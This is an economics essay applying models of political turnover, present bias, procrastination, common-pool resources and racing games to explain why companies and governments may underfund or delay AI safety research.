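The discount can also reverse for a simpler reason. In a chapter of Prosperi's *Essays on the Political Economy of Debt in Emerging Countries* (2015), Prosperi and Roberto Pancrazi find that disagreement over who gets what makes governments save rather than borrow under standard assumptions about risk aversion. This is probably because an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Suppose a party's supporters get 60% of national consumption when it governs and 40% when it doesn't, and the value to them of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square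 of their consumption. When out of power, they receive less of each extra dollar of national consumption but need it so much more that it is worth 1.5 times as much to them. In the formula, λ would be 1.5, and the party would save for its years in opposition. Aguiar and Amador rule this out by assuming that every party prefers spending to happen while it is in office.

λ can also be below 1 when leaders agree completely about policy. In *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2017), the two leaders who compete for office want the same public good, but whoever is in power diverts a little of the budget to private use. A leader who expects to lose these perks soon borrows more. Chatterjee and Eyigungor cite evidence from developing countries that one extra percentage point of growth during a leader's term is associated with a 6 to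 9 percentage point higher chance of re-election. In their model, weak growth makes leaders more short-sighted because it lowers their chance of staying in office. If AI companies work the same way, safety research with delayed returns is most at risk when sales disappoint and the chief executive's job is in danger, even if the company can still afford the research.

### From borrowing to investment

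The link between changing governments and present bias comes from work on why countries repay their debts. In *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Amador, 2004), a party that is unlikely to stay in power is unwilling to save, and it knows that the next government will be just as impatient and will spend any savings it inherits. The country therefore can't build up savings, and its leaders repay old loans because they will want new ones. Amador shows that this problem is equivalent to that of a hyperbolic consumer, who discounts the near future steeply and the distant future much less.

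Safety capital is harder to spend than savings. A new chief executive can't convert an alignment team's knowledge into cash, though she can move the researchers to product work or let their contracts expire. An incumbent therefore has less reason to fear that a successor will use up the safety capital she built, unless it needs constant funding to stay useful.

Aguiar and Amador apply the same idea to investment. Workers would gain from steady growth, but investors put money into the country only if they expect the government not to seize it, and a heavily indebted government has more reason to do so. Growth therefore requires the country to pay down its debt, so present incumbents consume less and later ones benefit. In the model, growth is slower where parties care more about being in office.

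It also predicts that the country eventually reaches the efficient level of capital, provided that its citizens are as patient as world financial markets and the parties' preference for office isn't infinitely strong. This happens because every incumbent discounts between two distant years just as a citizen would. The result depends on lenders and investors punishing governments that break their promises. Even if something similar held for safety spending, a catastrophe could come before spending reached the right level.

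The shortfall is permanent in *Barriers to Investment in Polarized Societies* (Azzimonti, 2011), which has no such punishments. The country has two regions with equal populations, each with its own party. The governing party taxes investment in both regions at the same rate, but spends the money on parks, schools and other local goods only in its own region. It spends too much, because money it leaves in the economy will partly pay for the other region's parks if it loses power. The resulting high taxes discourage private investment.

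Azzimonti predicts that investment falls as people care more about these local goods, which is her measure of polarization, and rises as the incumbent becomes likelier to stay. The formula in Azzimonti's working paper of the same title (2009) gives a rough size for the effect of losing office. If people care equally about private consumption and local goods, and the efficient rate of investment is 30% of output, investment is 13.8% of output under a government certain to stay and 11.7% under one with even odds of re-election. In this illustration, the chance of losing office lowers investment by about 15%, but most of the shortfall from the efficient rate comes from the tax itself.

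She also reports in her working paper that investment goods cost more, relative to consumption, in more polarized and less stable democracies. That fits the model, but this comparison across countries can't show that politics caused the difference.

### Does a secure leader invest more?

Azzimonti finds that a greater advantage for incumbents speeds growth, but Aguiar and Amador find that it slows growth. They point out that a long spell in office may also be the last, which makes it more attractive to act while it lasts. They also compare countries in which each party governs equally often in the long run and, unlike Azzimonti, rely on punishments.

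The weights in the table suggest how both can be right. A party with even odds of keeping control will fund a project that costs 10 now and pays off next year only if it prevents harm of at least 18.5. A party with an 80% chance of keeping control requires only 13.2, which is closer to the planner's 11.1.

Suppose a programme costs 10 a year for four years, starting today, and delivers its benefit in year ten. The planner requires a benefit of at least 99, an incumbent with even odds requires 118, and an incumbent with 80% persistence requires 136. The more secure incumbent requires the most because she expects to pay more of the later instalments out of her own budgets, while her chance of governing in year ten is hardly better than even. The example assumes that her successors keep paying, and it uses only the weights, leaving out the taxes, debts and punishments in the two models.

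OpenAI's four-year alignment effort required repeated instalments of this kind. When groups alternate in power, greater job security for incumbents may therefore help better filters and file protection more than basic research. A leader who will never return and doesn't care what follows has no such reason to wait for someone else's budget, and longer tenure makes her more willing to fund both kinds of work.

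### A catastrophe harms former leaders too

The main objection to using these models for AI safety is that safety spending may mainly prevent disasters that would harm former leaders as much as sitting ones. If so, λ should be close to 1 for its benefits, and the formula gives the planner's weight however likely the incumbent is to lose her job. λ could even be above 1 if a president has a bunker and a former president doesn't.

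But the cost of prevention still depends on who is in office. Safety spending takes money from the incumbent's own priorities, which she values most while in office. So the formula needs two out-of-office weights. Suppose λ is 1 for avoiding a catastrophe but still 0.2 for ordinary spending, and two parties are equally likely to hold office.

Suppose a project costs 10 this year and prevents a disaster next year that would harm everyone equally, in or out of office. The incumbent funds it if the harm to each person is above 11.1, because 0.9 × 11.1 is about 10. The planner counts the cost as 6, because the governing party's programmes that the money would otherwise fund are worth 10 to its own supporters and 2 to everyone else, or 6 on average. She therefore funds the project if the harm is above 6.7.

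The incumbent also sets a lower threshold for funding a later project than she would apply when the time comes. She would count the cost of the same project a year from now at 5.4, because she might be out of office by then, and would want it funded if the harm was above 6.7. When the year comes, whoever governs will fund it only if the harm is above 11.1. The ratio of 6.7 to 11.1 is 0.6, the same present bias as before. The incumbent values the benefit correctly but overvalues the cost.

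The objection is partly right. When λ was also 0.2 for benefits, the incumbent required at least 18.5, so a shared danger makes her more willing to spend. But it makes the planner more willing too, and the gap between them remains. That gap can be large. In the corrected version of Jones's model with a 5% extinction risk, multiplying the benefit by 0.6 lowers the best level of spending from 8.3% of GDP a year to between 2% and 3%. Dividing the cost by 0.6 has the same effect, because only the ratio of benefit to cost matters.

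The strength of this reply depends on what the money would otherwise buy. If a minister would use it to pay down debt, and both parties value that equally, the cost to her is the same in or out of office and the bias disappears. The bias is strong if she would spend the money on projects that only her own supporters want. A founder who owns much of an AI company loses from lower profits whether or not she still runs it. A hired chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's product launch loses from moving computing power to safety research only while she has the job. She may fear a catastrophe as much as anyone and still prefer to leave that move to the next chief executive.

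## Why each leader leaves the spending to the next one

A chief executive who leaves safety spending to her successor is relying on someone who will have the same reason to leave it to the next leader. Whether any of them spends the money depends on what each expects the others to do. Economists model this as a game between successive decision-makers, an idea first used to describe a single person who couldn't keep to a plan.

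### From one person to a line of leaders

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers someone who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods over many years and can revise the plan at any time. Even if nothing unexpected happens, he will usually abandon it. He keeps to it only if he discounts all future dates at a constant rate, because otherwise the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 changes when 1957 arrives. Someone who gives extra weight to the present keeps putting off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow, which Strotz called the "mañana effect". If he foresees this and can't bind himself, his best strategy is to choose the best plan among those he will carry out.

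Strotz also described a case much closer to political succession. A family of brothers lives on the income from an estate, and the oldest decides how to share it out. Each year he dies and the next oldest takes over, with his own view of how much each brother matters. The current head can put the estate into a trust that nobody can revoke, or he can give his favourites extra now because he knows later heads will favour them less.

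In *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, Phelps and Pollak (1968) applied the idea to generations that care about their descendants, but less than they care about themselves. A benefit k periods later gets the weight βδ^k, which is the present bias described earlier. In the 1990s the economist David Laibson used the same formula for a single person, treating her later selves as separate players she can't control. His 1997 paper *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* is the best-known version. The original use fits successive leaders better, because the players are different people.

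In a hypothetical fund that illustrates the formula, each year's leader spends part of the money on her own priorities and passes on the rest, which earns no interest. The value of her spending is logarithmic, so a 1% increase is always worth the same to her. With δ = 0.9, the planner spends 10% of the fund each year and has 35% of it left after ten years. A line of leaders with β = 0.6 spends 15.6% each year and has 18% left, although each leader would like her successors to spend only 10%.

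In this example, a leader with logarithmic values spends 15.6% whether she foresees her successors' behaviour or wrongly believes that they will be thrifty. Her beliefs matter much more when one leader has to pay for a whole programme.

### Who pays for a one-off programme

Suppose a safety programme costs 1 in the year it starts and ends an exposure to harm that costs 0.15 in every later year. A new leader takes over each year. There is no ordinary discounting (δ = 1), but each leader weights all later costs and benefits by β = 0.6, the figure found earlier for a party with even odds of governing. The numbers are invented. The basic structure, a single cost followed by a benefit in every later period, comes from *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000).

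The planner starts the programme at once, because each year of delay costs 0.15 and saves nothing. A leader who acts now pays 1. If she leaves it to a successor who acts k years later, the programme's cost and k years of exposure together count as β(1 + 0.15k) to her. She prefers to wait if

(1 − β) > 0.15βk

The leader saves 0.4 by passing the cost on to her successor and loses 0.09 for each year of exposure. She therefore accepts a delay of up to four years.

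Suppose she discounts only her successor's cost and counts the exposure fully, because it would harm her just as much out of office. The condition then becomes (1 − β) > 0.15k, and she accepts a delay of up to two years. The table shows each decision-maker's cost of leaving the programme to a successor, relative to a cost of 1 for acting now.

| Years until a successor acts | Planner | Leader who discounts everything later | Leader who counts the exposure fully |
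|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.35 |

Now suppose that every leader discounts everything later and correctly foresees what the others will do. Each leader acts only if she would otherwise wait at least five years for someone else to act. In one equilibrium, the leaders of years 0, 5, 10 and so on are prepared to act. The leader of year 0 knows that nobody else will act before year 5, so she pays for the programme. In another equilibrium, the leaders of years 4, 9, 14 and so on are prepared to act, and the first four leaders wait for the fifth. The delay adds 0.6 in exposure, which is more than half the price of the programme. The leaders have the same preferences in both equilibria and differ only in what they expect each other to do.

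*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) finds a similar dependence on expectations in a model of national saving. Each government weighs the welfare of the living and the unborn but ignores the dead, which can be enough to make its plans inconsistent. Because successive governments can't coordinate their beliefs, the country may settle at any capital stock within a range. Ekeland and Lazrak single out the equilibrium with the highest stock as the one successive governments would agree on. If safety capital works the same way, two countries with equally patient governments could end up with very different amounts of it.

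An end date for the exposure can determine which leader acts. Suppose the exposure will stop after 20 years, when the AI systems that cause it go out of use. A leader who expects no help from her successors pays only if at least 12 years of exposure remain, because each of those years is worth only 0.09 to her. The leader in office when 12 years remain would act, so the four leaders before her would wait for her. The leader in office when 17 years remain would have to wait five years, so she acts herself, and the programme starts three years late. The planner would still pay with only 7 years left, so if the exposure will last between 7 and 11 years, the planner would start the programme but no leader would, however good her foresight.

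With no end date, every year looks the same, and leaders who respond only to present conditions cannot agree on which of them should start the programme. In one equilibrium, each leader starts it with a probability of 22.5%. At that probability, a leader does equally well by starting it or waiting. The programme then starts about 3.4 years late on average, and there is an 8% chance that ten leaders in a row will leave it to the next.

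Longer terms change little in this example. If each leader serves four years and decides once, one term of exposure counts as 0.36 to her. She will leave the programme to the next leader but not to the one after that, so the longest delay is again four years.

### Leaders who expect too much of their successors

All of this assumes that leaders judge their successors correctly. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows how much the outcome depends on that assumption. In its example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss the film showing that day. The films get better each week, so he gives up a film worth 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on which Saturday he chooses. The report is worth the same whenever he finishes it.

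A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. Suppose instead that he has β = 1/2 and wrongly believes he will be disciplined from next week on. On the first Saturday he compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5 later, and goes to the film. He makes the same mistake for two more weeks and misses the best film. A person who has the same bias but foresees it knows that he would give in on the third Saturday, leaving only the fourth, so he writes the report on the second. Because he knows he will do this, he can safely go to the film on the first.

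In the safety example, overconfidence does more damage because nothing ever forces a leader to act. Each leader believes that her successor will behave like the planner and start the programme next year. Waiting therefore seems to cost her only 0.69, so she waits. Every later leader reasons the same way, and after 20 years the programme has still not started and the exposure has cost 3, three times the programme's price.

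This can happen even if leaders are only slightly biased towards the present. With β = 0.86, leaders who foresee their successors' behaviour delay the programme by at most one year. Overconfident leaders with the same β never start it, because next year's cost and exposure together count as 0.99, less than the cost of starting now. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when the cost is immediate and the benefit comes later, a small present bias can do severe harm only to people who don't foresee it.

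Their later paper also covers people who know they have a bias but underestimate it. It shows that even the slightest overconfidence of this kind can lead to severe procrastination. This happens in the safety example if each leader has β = 0.6 but believes that her successors have β = 0.63. She expects them to tolerate at most three years of delay, so she expects somebody to act within four years. Four years is just acceptable to her, so she waits. Each of her successors reasons the same way, and the programme never starts.

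For the postponement to be endless, such leaders must also fail to learn from experience. If ten leaders have already passed on the programme, the eleventh has good reason to think that the twelfth will too. She should then start it herself, since endless exposure is worse for her than paying 1. An individual may believe in his own willpower for years, but a leader can study her predecessors' record. Still, she can blame their delay on their own failings and expect better of her successor, especially if she hopes to choose him. Endless postponement therefore seems most likely where leaders know little about earlier decisions or have great faith in their successors.

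A more ambitious alternative can make overconfident leaders do less. Suppose a cheap programme costs 0.15 and ends 0.12 of the yearly exposure. If it is the only option, an overconfident leader with β = 0.6 starts it at once, because passing on the cost would save her only 0.06 and she counts another year of exposure as a loss of 0.072. Then someone proposes the full programme as an alternative, with 50 years of exposure still to come. The full programme is worth more overall, so she plans for her successor to start it next year. Each successor makes the same plan, and nobody starts either programme for about 20 years. Allowing her to adopt both would not help at the outset, since she sees no point in paying 0.15 for something she expects to replace within a year. For the same reason, a government that is always about to pass a comprehensive AI law may neglect simple reporting rules.

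Good foresight can also make people act too soon. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper would be better if he wrote it at the weekend, and Saturday is the best choice overall. But he knows that on Saturday he would put it off until Sunday, when writing it would be most burdensome, so he writes a worse paper on Friday. Similarly, a leader might rush into a weak safety programme because she expects her successor to delay a better one.

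Foresight may also help less with long projects than with one-off payments. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the economist Carolyn Fischer studied long tasks and found that even people who foresee their own procrastination can procrastinate substantially. Most alignment research is more like these tasks than like a programme that someone can buy in a single year.

Some leaders leave the spending to their successors because the programme isn't worth its price to them, even if nobody else will ever fund it. Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of keeping control each year, will never return to office once she loses it, and doesn't care what happens after she leaves. All the future protection she expects to enjoy in office is worth only 0.6 to her, so she would not pay 1 for the programme even if she knew that nobody else ever would. A leader who is only postponing the spending would pay if she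 learned that nobody else would act for five years. If the likely successor announces that she won't fund the work, the leader who is postponing may therefore decide to fund it now, but the first leader still won't.

### How a patient majority can still delay

A group can abandon its plans even if no one loses office or has a present bias. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv study groups whose members each discount at a constant rate but differ in patience. They show that any method of combining the members' preferences produces time-inconsistent decisions if it respects unanimous wishes and doesn't let one member decide alone.

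A hypothetical board has two directors, whose discount factors are 0.95 and 0.6. It decides on a project by averaging the values they place on it.

| When the benefit arrives | Patient director | Impatient director | Board's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In 1 year | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |
| In 10 years | 59.9 | 0.6 | 30.2 |
| In 11 years | 56.9 | 0.4 | 28.6 |

The board values a benefit 22.5% less if it arrives in a year instead of now, but only about 5% less if it arrives in year eleven instead of year ten. The impatient director hardly cares about either of those distant years, so the patient one decides between them. Suppose a safety project would cost 10 in year ten and prevent harm worth 12 in year eleven. Today the board values the cost at 3.0 and the benefit at 3.4, so it approves the project. When year ten comes, the impatient director cares as much about the present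 as his colleague does. The board then values the benefit at 9.3, less than the cost of 10, and cancels the project.

The board reverses its plan because it goes back to equal weights every time it meets. If it kept the weights implied by its original plan, the patient director would have nearly all the influence in year ten and the project would go ahead, but few boards would accept such a rule. Guaranteed tenure would correct a bias caused by the risk of losing office, but it would not help this board, because its members never change. A company could therefore keep postponing long-term safety research even if every director sincerely supports it.

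### When only the later firm has to meet a standard

A company can also leave safety work to whoever comes next even if it gives no extra weight to the present. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for medical use. Each can make the system safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

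In the simplest case, the firms split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the product to reach 0.49 but places the duty only on the specialist, total safety falls to 0.49, even though the product was already safer than the rule required. This happens because the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whether or not the developer does its share.

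In the worked example, the firms also renegotiate how they share the revenue, and the developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%. Its contribution to safety falls only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245. The shift in costs is clearer if the split stays equal, because by the paper's formulas the developer then contributes nothing to safety and the specialist contributes all of it. Under an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no requirement would, and the lowest requirements in that range reduce safety by almost a quarter.

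Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement has this effect however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets some. The proof covers the version of the model in which the firms invest only in safety. It also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither firm would add any without regulation, so a requirement on the specialist could not reduce it.

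Requirements on both firms work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than without regulation. Each firm wanted the other to invest more, but without the rules neither could trust the other to do so.

In this model the developer moves first and shifts a cost to the specialist, which does its work straight after. Neither firm postpones anything or discounts the future. In the safety example with successive leaders, the delay disappears if β is 1. The developer would still cut its spending, because it gains from the specialist's legal duty rather than from delay.

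A duty that falls only on a later leader can cause delay. Suppose a law requires the leader of year 4 to start the programme if nobody has done so by then. The leader of year 0 would have paid for it because nobody else was going to act before year 5, but now she waits for year 4, and so do the three leaders after her. If leaders are overconfident, the same law helps. They would never have started the programme themselves, but now it starts in year 4, provided that year's leader obeys the law instead of repealing it.

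## Safety as a common pool shared by rivals and successors

Two companies can use up the same protection at the same time, with no successor involved. Economists first modelled this kind of problem in fisheries, where a fish that one boat leaves in the sea may be caught by another. Under certain assumptions, the same equation describes both rivals who draw on a stock together and leaders who control it one after another.

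### Three kinds of pool

The pool may be a public budget. Parties, ministries and regions all want part of it, and whatever one of them leaves unspent, the others can spend. Safety research loses out on funding if its benefits reach everyone while rival projects benefit only the people who control the money.

The stock of safety capital can also be a common pool. Applying a research finding doesn't use it up, so the main danger is that each company or government contributes too little because it hopes to benefit from what the others produce. But someone can still reduce the stock, for example by moving safety researchers to product work.

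For AI companies, the pool may instead be a safety margin, meaning how much more capable AI can become before people can no longer control it. Each more capable model uses up some of the margin, and safety research restores it. This is the closest of the three to a fishery because companies make money by using up the margin, although nobody knows how to measure it as they would a fish stock.

### A fishery with several users

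Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, study two users who catch fish from one population. Each takes the other's behaviour into account and responds only to the present number of fish, as in any Markov perfect equilibrium. If y fish remain after this year's catch, next year's population is y^α, in units chosen so that an unfished population settles at 1. A lower α means faster regrowth, and α = 1 means none. The value of a catch is logarithmic, like the value of spending in the earlier example of a fund passed from leader to leader.

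Suppose a user leaves 1% more fish in the sea. Next year's stock is then α% larger, the following year's α²% larger, and so on. If she catches the same share of the stock every year, her own catches rise by the same percentages. With a = αδ, the total value of these increases today is proportional to

a + a² + a³ + … = a/(1 − a)

One more fish caught today is worth 1/c to her, where c is her catch. It also reduces the remaining stock by a fraction 1/y, which costs her a/(1 − a) times that fraction. She stops fishing when the two are equal, which happens at

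c = y(1 − a)/a

With a = 0.9, each user catches one-ninth of what remains afterwards. A single owner therefore catches one fish for every nine she leaves, so 90% of the stock survives. Two users catch two for every nine they leave, so 82% survives. With five users, it is 64%. In general, n users leave the share

a/(n − (n − 1)a)

In *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, Amir and Nannerup (2000) derive the results for a planner and for two users, and the same steps give the formula for *n* users. The planner leaves a share *a* of the stock however many people she feeds. The users leave less because each ignores the others' future catches.

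A modest difference in these shares can decide whether the stock survives. Amir and Nannerup also consider a population that grows by a fixed percentage each year. With δ = 0.9 and growth of 15%, the stock rises by 3.5% a year under a planner and shrinks by about 6% a year under two users. At any growth rate between about 11% and 22%, the stock grows indefinitely under a planner but shrinks toward zero under two users.

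### Leaders who take turns

Now suppose that n groups control the stock one at a time. Each is equally likely to govern in any later year, whoever governs now, and values consumption only while in office (λ = 0). An incumbent who leaves 1% more will benefit in a given later year only if she governs then, which has a probability of 1/n. The future benefit is therefore worth a/(1 − a) divided by n, and she consumes

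c = ny(1 − a)/a

She takes n times as much as each of the simultaneous users, but no one else takes anything, so the share left for next year is again a/(n − (n − 1)a). In the terms used earlier, turnover gives her a present bias of β = 1/n.

The effects of rivalry and turnover multiply. If two companies share a safety margin and two groups take turns controlling each company, the margin shrinks as if it had four users. The table extends the formula to such cases, with a = 0.9.

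| Who draws on the stock | Share left for next year |
|---|---|
| Planner | 90% |
| Two users at once, or two groups taking turns | 82% |
| Two companies, each controlled by two groups in turn | 69% |
| Five users at once, or five groups taking turns | 64% |
| Five companies, each controlled by two groups in turn | 47% |

Logarithmic utility makes the formula short, but rivals and successors leave the same share of the pool whenever relative risk aversion is constant. This condition means that doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by the same factor whether she is rich or poor. Each of n simultaneous users gets only 1/n of what a lone incumbent would consume, but under this condition the smaller amount doesn't change how she compares one year with another.

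The other assumptions matter more. If λ is 0.2 instead of 0, two groups taking turns leave 84%, slightly more than two rivals do. They leave about the same share if λ is 0 but the incumbent has an 80% chance of keeping control each year. Successors who share some goals, or who expect to stay, are therefore less wasteful than the same number of rivals who care only about their own catch.

Commitment also has different effects in the two cases. Amir and Nannerup show that if both users must announce all their future catches at the start and keep to them, they leave as much as the planner would. Each then knows that the other won't catch the extra fish she leaves, so she gets the full benefit of her restraint. An incumbent who could bind all her successors would make them leave 90%, but she would still leave only 82% herself this year, because binding them doesn't remove her own bias towards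 the present.

This remedy probably wouldn't work for AI companies. Amir and Nannerup point out that it requires a future without surprises and users who affect each other only through the stock, not by competing for customers. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) shows that users may restrain themselves without binding plans if they can punish past overuse.

### Underinvestment by a leader who never leaves

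The fishery shows that a common pool can cause overuse even if nobody loses control. Overuse can also happen under a single leader who governs for life, if she serves only part of the population.

*The Politics of FDI Expropriation* (Azzimonti, 2016) models a country whose workers belong to n groups of equal size. The governing group charges foreign companies for investing and gives the money to its own members. The charge discourages investment, which lowers everyone's future wages.

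Suppose the charge raises 1 per citizen and costs each citizen 1.5 in lost wages. A planner would refuse it. But with two groups, each member of the governing group receives 2 and loses 1.5, so that group imposes the charge even if it is certain to govern forever. With three groups, each member of the governing group would receive 3.

Azzimonti proves that the outcome is inefficient whenever there is more than one group, even if the incumbent has no chance of losing power. If utility is logarithmic and capital lasts only one period, the charge is too high and growth is too slow, and a better chance of staying in power changes neither. An incumbent who expects to stay has more reason to protect future investment, but her group will also be richer in those years and need the extra income less, and these two effects cancel exactly.

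They no longer cancel once the assumptions change, but job security still has little effect in her numerical example with ten groups. Raising the incumbent's chance of staying from 10% to 100% lowers the charge by less than one percentage point and raises annual growth by less than a tenth of a point. Adding more groups does much more damage, partly because each member of the governing group then gets a larger payment.

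Her data can't separate the two causes. Across 134 countries between 1984 and 2014, investors faced less risk where governments were more stable and more risk where religious tensions were higher. Ethnic tensions, which should also divide a country into competing groups, had no clear relationship to that risk. These are correlations, and something else may explain both instability and the risk to investors.

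If the same logic applies to an AI company, a chief executive with a completely secure job might still move computing power from safety research to the division she came from, because that division would get the benefit while the whole company would bear the risk. A board that considered the risk to every division might persuade her not to.

### Contributions that nobody can take back

Unlike a fish stock, safety capital exists only if someone builds it. How much people contribute depends partly on whether others can later take the contributions away. Marco Battaglini, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey study this in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), using a game in which several people repeatedly divide their resources between private consumption and a lasting shared good. They compare a version in which people can only add to the good with one in which they can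 also withdraw from it.

In a simplified example, two companies share a stock of safety capital, S, that never becomes obsolete. An extra unit costs 1 and gives each company a benefit of 1/√S every year, starting now. With δ = 0.9, a permanent benefit is worth ten times its yearly amount.

| Who builds the stock | Value of an extra unit to whoever pays | Stock at which building stops |
|---|---|---|
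| Planner | 20/√S | 400 |
| Two companies that can only add | 10/√S | 100 |
| Two companies that expect any extra to be withdrawn next year | 1/√S + 0.45 | About 3 |

In the last row, an extra unit protects both companies for one year. Each then withdraws half of it, which is worth 0.45 today. The expectation that both will withdraw whatever exceeds the usual level is self-fulfilling, because it leaves neither company a reason to build more. More hopeful expectations can support a larger stock, up to 100. Making contributions permanent therefore rules out the worst outcomes, but the stock still falls far short of the planner's 400, because each company ignores the benefit to the other.

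Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey tested their theory in a laboratory in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016). Participants repeatedly chose how much to keep and how much to put into a shared project that carried over from round to round. Only some groups could take resources back out. As predicted, the projects grew larger where nobody could do so, but in both cases they grew too slowly and stayed too small. Participants still contributed more than the theory predicted, and there was some evidence that they responded to each other's past behaviour, which a Markov perfect equilibrium rules out.

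The participants could see how large their project was and what it paid, which makes cooperation easier than in AI safety. But the difference between permanent and reversible contributions probably carries over. A company can't take back a method it has published, but it can close a safety team or cut its computing power. If rivals and successors expect such cuts, they have less reason to build up teams than to publish findings.

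### When rival companies slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would do this voluntarily.

In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance their systems, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable system is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Only the leading system uses up the safety margin, whereas in a fishery every boat's catch depletes the stock.

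The companies can race, developing at full speed forever, or pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does so that there is no risk. Let v be the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, G the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and L the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose the yearly hazard of disaster is the same no matter how far capability is ahead of safety.

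If both companies slow down together, each gives up profit growth of (1 − v)(G − L). If the hazard is lower than this, slowing down isn't worth the lost growth, and only racing is stable. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − v)G. If the hazard is higher than that, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two levels, racing and slowing down together are both equilibria.

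The table applies these formulas to invented values of G = 20% and L = 10% a year.

| Speed of safety, relative to full speed | Only racing is stable | Racing and pacing are both stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hazard below 5% a year | 5–10% | Above 10% |
| 80% | Below 2% | 2–4% | Above 4% |
| 95% | Below 0.5% | 0.5–1% | Above 1% |

Two selfish companies can therefore restrain themselves if they fear a disaster enough. In the middle range, both would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because it reduces the growth the companies must give up. But if the hazard rises steadily as capability gets further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

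Restraint also depends on starting early. If both companies' capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so they race. Companies that would have held back from the start may therefore find it unprofitable to begin later.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. With v = 50%, the values of G and L above, a discount rate of 12% a year and a hazard of 6%, pacing can survive a delay of up to about three years. A six-month delay would rule out pacing only if the hazard were between 5% and about 5.2%. In this example, a few months of secrecy therefore matter only when pacing is barely worthwhile. Fudenberg and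 Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Nobody in the model pays for safety research, though both companies would gain from it. With the same parameter values, raising the speed of safety from 50% to 60% of full speed makes each pacing company about 17% more valuable, whichever of them pays. Even companies that manage to avoid racing would therefore each have a reason to let the other pay. The companies also ignore any harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that taking it into account would make pacing easier to sustain.

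### Why companies may race against their own interest

A second model from 2026 gives less reason to expect fear to restrain companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

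When more than a critical number of companies are racing to achieve AGI, they keep racing even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that building AGI first is worth 100 to a company if all goes well, that every company loses 200 in a catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is 40%. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while another wins can expect −80. The example uses invented numbers and holds the risk fixed, but it shows how a company could sincerely warn about AGI and still try to build it first.

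The two models differ partly in how companies can respond to a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment, so a pause by one can lead to a pause by both. Fudenberg and Koh classify the AGI model among those in which each company decides only once. Fear is therefore more likely to slow a race if companies can see what their rivals are doing and have time to respond.

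Restraint can spread in the AGI model too if a company can commit to it in advance. According to the Harris School's account, if a company convincingly promises to develop more slowly and safely, its rivals should slow down as well. In the fishery, by contrast, one user's restraint leads the other to catch more. With a = 0.9, if one of two users catches ten fewer fish, the other catches one more in the same year.

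Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of those resources on safety. Above that number, it raises the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project that competes with the companies.

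### Do safety findings reach rivals?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge protects both companies equally. If one company kept its findings secret, its rival's AI capabilities could far exceed what the rival knew how to control, while the company's own did not.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that much safety knowledge spreads. People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily be kept from using it. AI researchers have traditionally posted their papers and code openly, so even findings that a company protects at first tend to influence the whole field. But when one project uses the computing power and specialists needed to produce these findings, it leaves less for others.

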